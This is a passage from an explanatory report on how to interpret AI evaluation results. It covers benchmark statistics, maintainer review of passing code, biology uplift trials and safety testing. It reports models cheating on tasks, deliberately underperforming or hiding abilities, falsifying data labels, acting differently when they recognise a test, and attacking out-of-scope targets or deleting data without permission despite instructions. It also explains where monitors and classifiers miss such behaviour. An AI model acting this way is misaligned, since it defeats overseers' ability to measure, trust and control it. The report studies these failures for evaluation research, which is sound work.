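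The remedy that follows from Shao and colleagues' work is to close the shortcuts and rerun the affected tasks. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can also affect how often a model cheats, so clearer instructions might help. Neither would solve the problem if a model learned to cheat without METR noticing. METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was fairly easy to see, and said that much less visible misbehaviour in a future model could be more concerning.

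### From passing tests to usable code

A model may solve every task honestly and still get a false pass if the tasks are narrower than the claim being tested. SWE-bench Verified checks whether a repair passes a set of tests. The maintainers who decide which changes to accept in a real project also care whether the code is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working.

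METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports an experiment on this difference. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project's code; merging it means accepting it.) Four active maintainers from three SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 repairs by AI models without knowing who or what had written them. The models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 repairs by human programmers that the projects had accepted months or years earlier.

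The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human repairs, so their decisions were fairly noisy or their standards had changed. To allow for this, METR divided acceptance rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% of its repairs accepted would get an adjusted rate of 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance rates were on average 24 percentage points below benchmark scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 35 points before it. METR estimates that, even after allowing for noise, maintainers would reject roughly half of the repairs that pass the tests.

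Whether a pass was false depends partly on why the repair was rejected. Some repairs didn't fix the reported fault properly or broke other parts of the program, so their passes were false even as claims that the model had repaired the software. Other repairs worked but had poor style or ignored the project's standards. Their passes are false only if readers take them to mean that the code is ready to use.

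METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. Each model had one attempt with no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise their work after a review, and better prompts might have fixed many of the style problems. Treating the rejections as proof of inability would risk a false fail.

The study has other limits. It used one harness, the maintainers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and the newest model was from 2025. METR also found that acceptance rates improved 9.6 points a year more slowly than benchmark scores, but it calls this evidence weak. The difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that had been the best available at release.

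METR assumed that maintainers would reject any repair that failed the tests. To check, it had maintainers review 31 such repairs for 27 tasks, and they would accept a repair for only one of the tasks. This result is compatible with OpenAI's audit, which found serious faults in at least 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. A repair can fix the described bug and fail an unfair test, yet still be too untidy for a maintainer to accept. A benchmark score can therefore include both false passes and false fails.

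A rejected repair may still save someone time. In a smaller experiment, METR's *Research Update* (2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from two open-source projects. The model passed the tests 38% of the time, but none of the 15 repairs METR's researchers examined was ready to merge. They estimated that a person would need about 26 minutes to finish a repair that had passed, compared with the average of 1.3 hours the original programmers took per task. These were rough estimates from four repairs, but they suggest the model had done much of the work.

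Acceptance by a maintainer isn't a perfect standard either. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) examined 600 rejected pull requests by AI agents and found that reviewers had abandoned 38% of them, so those rejections are weak evidence about the code. Maintainers also wrongly accept some code. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) cites a study of 1,210 merged bug fixes in which acceptance was a poor indicator of the code's later quality.

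### From biology questions to laboratory work

Test results are an even less reliable guide to practical use when a person has to carry out the model's advice. METR's *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. Developers and governments worry about misuse because such a model might enable a beginner to do laboratory work that would otherwise be too difficult.

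Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a randomised trial. They gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to work on five tasks that together model the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety filters that might have blocked answers.

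The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 with AI did (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial found no benefit on this measure but couldn't rule out that AI more than doubled the chance of success.

So few people finished that the trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed without AI, they had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

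Other results suggested a modest benefit. Participants with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. In growing cells, one of those four, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of participants without AI, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, but the interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI tended to get further through the procedures, even when they didn't finish.

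The benchmark scores may have accurately measured the models' ability to answer expert questions, but it was doubtful to infer from them what a beginner could do in a laboratory. Experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, while a beginner may not know what to ask or when an answer is wrong. The models often gave participants incorrect genetic sequences and materials. Some of the work also depends on manual skill, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

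*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a computer-based study from the same month, found a much larger benefit. Beginners with language models outperformed beginners with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts. The results may differ because answering questions and doing the physical work require different abilities, but the two studies also used different participants and tasks.

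Hong and colleagues' result may also understate what people could do with the models they tested. Two in five participants with AI never uploaded an image, although the models could have examined photographs of their experiments. Luca Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, points out in his essay for METR that people may take time to learn to use a model well, and that outside developers may take months to build useful tools around it. The trial tested the models with these particular users, so its result could be a false fail if read as a claim about what a more skilled user could achieve.

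The result is even weaker evidence about later models. Most of the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate of risk. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with genetic sequences, and future beginners may be better at using models. Nobody can estimate the size of either effect from the 2025 data.

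Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check what benchmark scores mean in practice. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four over a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models.

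## Estimating the difference between a result and a capability

Part of the difference between a model's score and its capability comes from luck, and an evaluator can estimate the likely size of that part from the test results. The rest comes from the harness, the prompts, the scoring rule and any shortcuts, and she needs other evidence to estimate it.

### Sampling error and systematic error

*Sampling error* is the difference between a model's score and the average it would get over endless tasks of the same kind under the same protocol. *Systematic error* is the difference between that average and the capability in the target claim. If p is the model's long-run success rate under the protocol, p* is its rate under the conditions of the target claim, and n is the number of independent tasks, the expected squared error of the score is

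(p − p*)² + p(1 − p)/n

Only the second term shrinks as the evaluator adds tasks. In the invented 20-task test, suppose the model's long-run rate is 40% in the plain harness and 65% in the better one, and the target claim allows the better harness. The typical error of the plain-harness score (the square root of the expression) is about 27 percentage points with 20 tasks and about 25 with either 200 or 2,000.

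An uncertain answer key also causes systematic error. In medicine, experts often disagree about the right answer. *The Evaluation Gap in Medicine, AI and LLMs* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that even an expert can almost never get a high score unless the answers in the key are nearly certain. If experts choose the key's answer 70% of the time, an expert can expect to score about 70%, however many questions the test has. Where experts disagree widely, an expert may do little better than someone who answers at random. The paper recommends reporting results separately for questions with high and low expert agreement, especially if the overall score is below 80%.

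### What a small sample can show

For 8 solved tasks out of 20, the exact 95% interval for the model's long-run rate is about 19% to 64%. A model with a long-run rate of 19% would solve 8 or more tasks only 2.5% of the time, and one with a rate of 64% would solve 8 or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval includes the 50% threshold, so the evaluator can't tell from the failing result whether the model's long-run rate is above or below 50%, even in the plain harness. At the same 40% score, the evaluator would need about 110 tasks for the interval to exclude 50%.

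If the model solves none of the 20 tasks, the evaluator can calculate the highest success rate reasonably compatible with that result. A model with success rate p fails all 20 with probability (1 − p)^20, which falls to 5% when p is about 14%, so the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 14%. To bring the bound below 1%, she would need 299 failures in a row. Even then, the bound would apply only to this protocol and might not hold under other conditions. In the earlier experiment, a model scored 0.4% without a code tool but often succeeded with one.

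Many evaluators use a simpler formula for the interval, which relies on the central limit theorem (the result that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve):

s ± 1.96 × √(s(1 − s)/n)

For 8 out of 20, this gives 19% to 61%, close to the exact interval. For 0 out of 20, it gives 0% to 0%, as if 20 failures proved that the model could never succeed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found in simulations that these intervals were usually too narrow in small tests. Even with 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They recommend a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, an approximation that works better in small samples. They consider the exact interval safe but often wider than necessary. For 8 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 22% to 61%, so using it instead of the exact interval wouldn't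 change the conclusion here.

The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results many times, doesn't solve the problem. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compares interval methods on real evaluation data. With 15 pass-or-fail items, the bootstrap's 95% intervals contained the true value 85.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals contained it 96.1% of the time.

These calculations assume independent tasks. If the 20 tasks come from four software projects, with five tasks each, a model that misunderstands one project may fail all five of that project's tasks. With a correlation of 0.3 between tasks from the same project, the 20 tasks provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for grouped tasks also produced intervals that were too narrow in small tests.

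To judge how easily luck could explain the difference between the two harnesses, an evaluator needs the result for each task in both, not just the totals. If the model solved the same 8 tasks in both harnesses and 5 more in the better one, five results changed, all in the same direction. When the choice of harness makes no real difference, five changes will all go the same way about 6% of the time. But the totals would also be 8 and 13 if the model gained eight tasks and lost three, and a split at least that uneven happens by luck about 23% of the time.

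### Accuracy on a benchmark and on similar tasks

An interval also depends on what the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on all potential questions similar to those. Readers usually want to know generalized accuracy. Evaluators report a score because they expect it to hold beyond the items they tested, as the Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* explains.

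Suppose an evaluator runs each of n tasks k times. Let W be the average variation between runs on the same task, and B the variation in the model's success rate from task to task. The variances of the two estimates are then

benchmark accuracy: W/(nk)

generalized accuracy: B/n + W/(nk)

If the model always solves the same 8 of 20 tasks and always fails the other 12, the within-task variance W is zero. The evaluator knows the benchmark accuracy exactly, but her interval for accuracy on similar tasks still runs from 19% to 64%, however often she repeats the test. If the model instead has a 40% chance of solving each task, the between-task variance B is zero, and ten runs of each task are as informative as one run of 200 tasks.

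A model's results can vary between runs on the same question and between questions in the same task. NIST describes two tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, one about simple tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each table question more consistently from run to run than each logic question, but their success varied more across the table questions. Repeated runs would therefore improve an estimate of the models' general ability less for tables than for logic.

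Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks. They compared plain averages with a *generalized linear mixed model*, a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability together, much as item response theory does. The two methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The mixed model's intervals were narrower, but it requires more assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check against the data. Some pairs of language models differed clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A reader who mistook benchmark accuracy for generalized accuracy could therefore infer a difference in ability that the evidence didn't support.

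Generalized accuracy still covers only similar questions under similar conditions. It doesn't correct for an unsuitable harness or for answers the model saw in training. The interval is also calculated as if the benchmark were a random sample of the wider class, but benchmark designers usually write and select their questions deliberately.

### Why a pass and a fail carry different weight

An evaluator can combine luck and systematic error by asking how often her test would give each result if the ability were present and if it were absent. Let π be her probability that the model has the ability before the test, d the chance that a model with the ability passes, and f the chance that a model without it passes anyway. Bayes' rule then gives

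P(able | fail) = π(1 − d) / [π(1 − d) + (1 − π)(1 − f)]

P(able | pass) = πd / [πd + (1 − π)f]

Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has an ability. A capable model has a 70% chance of passing the test, and an incapable one has a 2% chance. After a pass, the probability that the model has the ability is 0.35/0.36, or about 97%. After a fail, it is 0.15/0.64, or about 23%, so a fail leaves much more uncertainty than a pass.

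The probability after a fail depends mainly on the 70%, which represents how well the test brings out an ability that is there:

| Chance that a capable model passes | Probability of ability after a fail | Probability of ability after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 98% |
| 90% | 9% | 98% |
| 70% | 23% | 97% |
| 50% | 34% | 96% |
| 30% | 42% | 94% |
| 10% | 48% | 83% |

If the elicitation has a 10% chance of bringing out the ability, a fail barely changes the evaluator's opinion of whether the model has it. So she can't interpret a fail without some idea of the elicitation quality, although she can interpret a pass fairly well over most of the range of elicitation quality.

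The strength of a pass as evidence depends mainly on the 2% chance that an incapable model passes. If shortcuts raise that chance to 20%, a pass leaves a 78% probability that the model is capable, down from 97%. A fail can be stronger evidence than a pass. If a capable model passes 95% of the time and an incapable one 20%, a pass raises the probability that the model is capable from 50% to 83%, while a fail lowers it to 6%. The usual view that success is more informative than failure assumes that incapable models pass less often than capable ones fail, which may be wrong on a benchmark with published answers.

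A 70% chance of passing is plausible for the 20-task test. A model that solves 60% of such tasks in a suitable harness has about an 87% chance of reaching the threshold. If there is also a one-in-five chance that the evaluator's harness hides the ability completely, the model's chance of passing is 0.87 × 0.8, or about 70%. The 2% chance is plausible only for a model well below the threshold. A model that solves 40% of such tasks passes by luck 24% of the time, so a pass is much weaker evidence that a model solves 60% rather than 40% than the 2% figure would suggest.

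The starting probability also matters. If a model's predecessor could do the tasks easily, the evaluator might start with a 90% probability that the model has the capability, and a fail would lower that to about 73%. A probability that high after a fail would be a good reason to look for a fault in the test.

A second failure adds strong evidence that a model lacks a capability only if the second test doesn't share the first one's flaws. If a capable model has a 70% chance of passing each of two independent tests, failing both would lower the probability that the model has the capability from 50% to about 9%. Repeating the test in the same unsuitable harness would add much less evidence.

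### Testing the method on known answers

An evaluator can find out how often her elicitation works by trying it on models whose abilities she already knows. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) describes models trained to perform like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The score with the password showed what each model could do, and the researchers then tried to recover that performance without the password.

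Fine-tuning on good examples recovered nearly all the hidden performance in programming and mathematics, often after only a few examples. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Performance at explaining mistakes in code stayed well below the known level regardless of the number of examples. Examples from a weaker model recovered only part of the ability. When the researchers had no examples but could mark answers right or wrong, they recovered most of the performance in programming and in explaining mistakes. They recovered less in mathematics, because the locked model rarely produced a correct answer to learn from.

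*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) describes similar experiments. According to *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), prompting alone recovered the models' actual performance on multiple-choice questions, but on programming, one type of restricted model recovered only with fine-tuning. An evaluator who relied on prompting would therefore have underestimated that model's programming ability.

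Results like these could supply the missing figure in the Bayes calculation. Suppose an evaluator tries her elicitation on 20 restricted models and recovers the ability in 14. Her estimate is 70%, but the exact interval runs from 46% to 88%. With the other figures unchanged, the probability that a model has the ability despite failing could be anywhere from about 11% to 36%.

The estimate may also be too optimistic for ordinary models. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that they trained their models to do the tasks well before hiding the ability, which may have made it easier to recover. A naturally hidden ability may depend on context in more complicated ways than whether the prompt contains a password. Most of their models had about seven billion parameters, and the experiments didn't measure what better tools or a better harness would add.

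Evaluators can test a whole decision procedure in the same way. *A Bounded Evaluation Protocol for Representational Systematicity* (Cao and Wang, 2026) studies whether a language model uses a particular internal signal to produce its answers. A signal may be present in the network without affecting the output, so finding it doesn't show that the model uses it. The paper's procedure combines several kinds of evidence and returns "undetermined" when the evidence is incomplete or conflicting.

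They tried it on 41 cases in which they knew whether the model used the signal. It did in 7 cases and didn't in 34:

| Rule for concluding that the model uses the signal | False positives among the 34 cases |
|---|---|
| The signal is present | 13 |
| Changing the signal changes the output, without further checks | 7 |
| The full procedure | 1 |

The full procedure also identified all 7 true cases. It gave no answer in 6 of the 41 cases, all of them among the other 34. If Cao and Wang had required an answer in every case, it could have made as many as 7 false positives, so some of its advantage may come from these abstentions.

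Because the panel is small, the exact 95% interval for the false-positive rate is wide, from about 0.1% to 15%, and a perfect result on 7 true cases is compatible with a long-run success rate as low as 59%. The experiments concern signals inside small T5 models, an older family of language models, so these error rates don't apply to capability verdicts. But capability evaluators could copy the design's use of known cases and its option to give no verdict. Cao and Wang also limit each negative finding to the kinds of signal they searched for. A capability evaluator could likewise list the harnesses, prompts and budgets with which a model failed.

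### Whether behaviour can show that an ability is absent

Elicitation may fail because a model deliberately performs below its ability. Mahran argues that an evaluator who sees only behaviour can then never show that the model lacks an ability.

His argument starts from the distinctions that a model or an evaluator can draw between inputs. If a model can't tell two inputs apart, it must respond to both the same way. When the two inputs need different answers, it will get at least one wrong, and an evaluator who tests both will find the error. But a model that draws every distinction its evaluator draws, and more, could respond as if it didn't notice the extra ones, and so behave exactly like a weaker model.

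In Mahran's example, a judge presents 20 worked solutions that each end in a digit from 0 to 9. Each digit has one solution with valid reasoning and one with flawed reasoning. The judge reads only the final digit, so the judge can detect a model that misreads 8 as 3, but can't distinguish a model that notices flawed reasoning from one that doesn't when both return the right digit every time. A second judge who reads the reasoning could confirm that a model notices the flaws, if the model shows it. If the model hides the ability, the second judge sees the same failures as in a model that lacks it.

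Mahran concludes that a developer who uses only behavioural tests to show that a model lacks an ability must assume the model cooperated. If a model perfectly imitates one that lacks the ability, trying harder to elicit the ability doesn't help. A more discerning evaluator can detect an imperfect imitation, but a difference between two models' behaviour still doesn't prove that one of them is hiding something.

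This conclusion is hard to dispute for exact imitation, partly because it is close to a tautology that nobody can distinguish two systems by their behaviour if they always behave alike. Whether it matters for a particular evaluation depends on whether the model could and would produce such an imitation. Mahran's proof shows only that a suitable pattern of responses exists. The model would also have to know how a weaker model behaves and work out those responses, and he doesn't estimate how likely either is.

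The Bayes calculation shows roughly how much this possibility matters. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model with the ability would hide it perfectly, and otherwise the test always brings it out. If the model is 50% likely to have the ability before the test, and a model without it has a 2% chance of passing, a fail lowers the probability that the model has the ability to about 9%. Better elicitation can't lower that figure further, because the test already brings out any ability that isn't perfectly hidden. If the chance of perfect hiding is 1%, a fail lowers the probability to about 1%. So a fail can be strong evidence, though not proof, that the model lacks the ability. The evaluator must justify her estimate of how likely hiding is with something other than the same test results.

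Several of Mahran's other assumptions are also stronger than real evaluations allow:

- The evaluator tests every relevant input. In practice she can test only a small share, so a real inability may escape her too.
- The model keeps no memory between tests, and always gives the same response to the same input. Mahran extends the result to random responses: a model that can't tell two inputs apart passes his test on both with a probability of at most one in four. Repeating each test m times reduces that to (1/4)^m.
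- A model either distinguishes two inputs or doesn't. Real models may distinguish them only some of the time, and Mahran leaves open whether his results carry over.

His theory also concerns the ability to distinguish inputs, which a task may require but is not enough to do the task. A program that copies its input distinguishes all inputs, even if it understands none. Most wrong answers from a language model that can copy its prompt are therefore failures of some other ability, so his result about detecting weakness doesn't explain them. His result about imitation applies more widely because it covers the model's whole behaviour.

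The experiments on restricted models are compatible with Mahran's argument, because some prompts exposed a difference between those models and a weaker one, and fine-tuning changed the models themselves. Mahran also discusses an experiment by Tice and colleagues (2025), who added random noise to models' weights. When the models had been told to underperform, the noise raised their scores significantly in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Adding noise also changed the models, so his limit on what an evaluator can learn from an unchanged model's behaviour doesn't apply. Developers and others with access to the weights can use such evidence, but outside evaluators who can only send prompts can't.

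Mahran predicts that more effort on elicitation won't make hidden ability easier to detect, but that a more discerning evaluator may. He excludes cases in which elicitation breaks the concealment, which include much of what Greenblatt and colleagues and Hofstätter and colleagues observed. An evaluator can't know beforehand whether better elicitation would break a model's concealment, so his prediction gives her little reason to stop trying it.

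### Predicting results on harder tasks

An evaluator can also check a capability estimate by using it to predict results that were not used to make it. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes such a test on tasks in science, mathematics, programming and cybersecurity. The researchers treated a task as easy if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They then tried to predict how newer models would do on harder tasks from records of those models solving the easy ones.

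All the records showed correct solutions, so the scores could not be used to tell which model was better. The most accurate method had a language model compare pairs of records and judge which came from the more capable model. Over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the method's mean squared error was 0.26 on the ability scale of item response theory. A baseline that estimated every new model's ability as the average for models from the previous half-year had an error of 1.37.

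The typical error was therefore about 0.5 units instead of 1.2. On the simplest version of the scale, an error of 0.5 means a model with a predicted 50% chance of solving a task might really have a 62% chance. The baseline was fairly easy to beat because it assumed that new models were no better on average than old ones. A baseline that included the usual rate of improvement would have been harder to beat.

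The improvement was statistically significant in programming and cybersecurity, but not in science or mathematics. The method did no better than the baseline in four of the ten science and mathematics cases, which covered each field over five half-year periods from early 2024 to early 2026. It beat the baseline on all six closed commercial models tested, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but the researchers tested these only on programming.

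The largest failure came in early 2025, when developers introduced the first reasoning models in the data. The method underestimated the mathematical ability of five of them by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With an error that large, a model with a predicted 50% chance of solving a task would actually solve it about 89% to 95% of the time. The method relied on a relationship between records and ability estimated from older models, and that relationship changed with the new type of model. An evaluator who had checked the method only on the previous generation would have had no warning.

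An accurate prediction doesn't fully validate a capability estimate either, because the "true" ability in this study was also estimated from test results. If an unsuitable harness lowered a model's results on both the easy and the hard tasks, the prediction could be accurate even though the model could do much better in another harness.

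## Safety tests, where a pass means the behaviour did not appear

A model passes a safety test if it doesn't show some harmful behaviour, such as helping with an attack, lying about its work or entering a system without permission. One success on a capability test can show that a model has the capability, but no number of passed safety tests shows that a harmful behaviour will never occur. An evaluator can claim at most that the behaviour is rare, and she usually wants to claim this for conditions she hasn't tested.

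### Three meanings of "safe"

People who call a model safe may mean that it can't do a dangerous thing, that it wouldn't do it, or that safeguards would stop it.

| Claim | What a pass means | What can make the pass false |
|---|---|---|
| The model can't do it | Evaluators tried to get the model to do it and failed | Weak elicitation, a small budget, or a model that hides its ability |
| The model wouldn't do it | The model had an opportunity and didn't take it | A rate too low for the test to catch, conditions unlike real use, or a model that recognises the test |
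| Safeguards would stop it | Attackers tried to get past the safeguards and failed | Real attackers who are more skilled or persistent, or a product with different safeguards |

A model passes a test of inability by failing a capability test, so anything that makes a capable model fail also creates false assurance of safety. In 2024, AISI published a template for arguing that a model is unable to hack, but such arguments have since become hard to defend for the strongest models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, as Engadget reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

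According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Sol's failures don't rule out success with a better harness, more money or a human guide, which AISI says could improve the results.

A test of what a model would do has to give it a real opportunity to misbehave, because a model that couldn't have misbehaved passes without showing restraint. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a test, which OpenAI built after its agents broke out of a hacking evaluation in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The evaluators set very hard hacking tasks and planted an easier but forbidden route to the answer. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden route in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. Astra could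 probably have used the route, which was about as difficult as the benchmark's easier tasks, so the result is some evidence of restraint. OpenAI cautions that it doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary elsewhere.

The results of safeguard tests depend on how hard the attackers try. The security company Gray Swan tested a version of Astra, with safeguards enabled, against malicious instructions hidden in the material it worked on. Over 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated chance of at least one success was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. If attempts were independent and equally likely to work, each would have about a 0.6% chance of success in Astra's case. A test with one attempt would then find no failure more than 99% of the time, while an attacker with 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 45% of the time. The real figure for 100 attempts is probably lower,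 because in some scenarios the attack may never work.

Safeguards can also stop working. In October 2026, AISI reported that filtering the training data of biological models was an effective safeguard, but that fine-tuning might undo it.

OpenAI has placed Astra at the Critical level of its own safety framework and no longer claims that the model is incapable of dangerous hacking. Its case for releasing Astra therefore depends on what the model would do and what the safeguards would stop.

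### What 3,000 clean runs show

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 3,000 opportunities to misbehave and it takes none. She can calculate an upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour just as she would on the success rate of a model that fails every task. After n independent clean runs, the one-sided 95% bound is about 3/n, or 0.1% here. At that rate, a million uses would produce about 1,000 events. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but this test can't establish that. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the evaluator would have a 74% chance of seeing no misbehaviour, yet a million uses would produce about 100 events. Lowering the bound to one event per million uses would take about three million clean runs.

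OpenAI used a larger sample than most. It took 54,218 tasks from its employees' use of Codex and had Astra redo the last step of each with simulated tools. A monitoring model then graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged nothing at level 4, the grade for behaviour that is part of a broader harmful plan, so the upper bound on its rate is about 55 events per million tasks. It flagged 34 of Astra's actions at level 3, which includes deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's level 3 rate was about 630 flags per million tasks.

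The level 4 bound holds only if the monitor catches every case. If it caught only half, the bound would double to about 110 per million. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to reveal misbehaviour there. Some of Astra's advantage at level 3 could therefore come from misbehaviour the monitor missed.

The bound is also much weaker if the runs aren't independent. If the 3,000 runs cover 30 scenarios with 100 runs each, and each scenario either always or never triggers the behaviour, the upper bound on the share of scenarios that trigger it is about 10%.

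A bound also holds only for use that resembles the test. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, had Astra label data in a simulated research project on the welfare of AI models. In 20,000 runs the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate labels would cause, and Astra falsified no labels, which gives an upper bound of 0.015%. In 10,000 ordinary runs, without the explanation, Astra falsified labels in 17, or 0.17%. An evaluator who applied the bound from the first version to the second would have understated the rate by a factor of more than ten.

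Unrepresentative tests can also make a model look worse than it is. OpenAI built many of its safety tests from cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns readers not to take the error rates as typical of ordinary use.

### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaved well only when it noticed a test could pass every safety test it recognised and misbehave in use.

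Researchers usually measure a model's awareness of being tested by counting how often it mentions a test in its written reasoning. In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental OpenAI training run. Astra's rates a year later depend heavily on the test. In the Codex simulation, Astra showed awareness in 9.6% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.8%. The rate was 0.76% in the original work records, which came from several models, so models sometimes suspect a test during real work.

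In Apollo's tests, Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at the extra-high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment, meaning how well its aims match what its developers intend.

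GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being tested than GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. He expects future versions to always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes its approach. Two models are weak evidence for that forecast, but an evaluator would be unwise to assume that this awareness will go away.

How much awareness weakens a result depends on what the model does with it. Suppose a model recognises a share a of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other runs are informative about real use, so the upper bound after n clean runs rises from 3/n to

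3 / ((1 − a)n)

If the model recognises half of 3,000 tests, the bound rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, which may not matter much. If it recognises 95%, the bound rises to 2%. These figures hold only if the model is equally likely to recognise every kind of test. If it mainly recognises the scenarios that offer a chance of serious misbehaviour, perhaps because they look contrived, the evaluator may have almost no informative runs of those scenarios.

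To check whether awareness of being tested could explain Astra's better results in the Codex simulation, OpenAI dropped every task on which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer on all tasks. This is good evidence that written awareness does not explain the difference, but a model may recognise a test without writing it down. OpenAI suggests treating a test much like a contaminated one if the model reasons about how it will be graded.

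Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. The model may take a forbidden action because it believes the situation is not real.

### GPT-6 Astra with its classifiers off

This is the main difficulty in interpreting a result that AISI published in September 2026. AISI gave models hard hacking tasks in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident, and counted how often they completed an attack on targets outside the task's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, which are separate software that detects and blocks this kind of activity.

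OpenAI explains that AISI has also switched classifiers off in other tests to measure a model's underlying capability. Switching them off also helps show what a model would do. With classifiers on, Astra might have completed no attacks either because it never tried or because the classifiers blocked it, and the completion rate alone wouldn't show which.

The rate for the released product depends on what share of attempts its classifiers miss. If they missed 1%, about 0.3% of runs in this situation would end in a completed attack, and if they missed 20%, about 6% would. AISI tested with the classifiers off, so its result doesn't indicate which figure is closer. The result also isn't a rate for ordinary use, since few users give a model a hacking task after several attempts at it have failed.

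Instructions also made a large difference. According to OpenAI, Astra attacked targets outside the task's scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. The 12% comes from the system card, which OpenAI published before AISI reported 29.2%. The two figures may be based on different runs or different actions. Either way, a claim about what Astra would do has to include the instructions it was given.

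Other language models produced all the responses to Astra's actions in the simulation. Astra often considered that its environment might be simulated and sometimes correctly pointed out inaccuracies. If it attacked only after correctly concluding that the targets were fake, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it would treat real ones. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrongly described real systems as simulated before acting outside their permitted scope, so a model's belief that its target is fake does little to protect a real one.

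Models have also taken unsanctioned actions outside simulations. In July 2026 AISI tested seven models in 122 runs with live internet access. Civil Service World reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that in 10 of those runs an agent acted without permission against real people or organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took most of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took some. Neither model was on sale in the configuration AISI tested. The actions aren't direct evidence about Astra because other models took them, but they make it harder to dismiss the September result as play-acting.

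The difference between Astra's and Sol's rates is probably more informative than either rate alone, because AISI tested both models in the same kind of simulation. Some of that difference could still come from Astra recognising the simulation more often than Sol did.

### How the permitted answers shape a verdict

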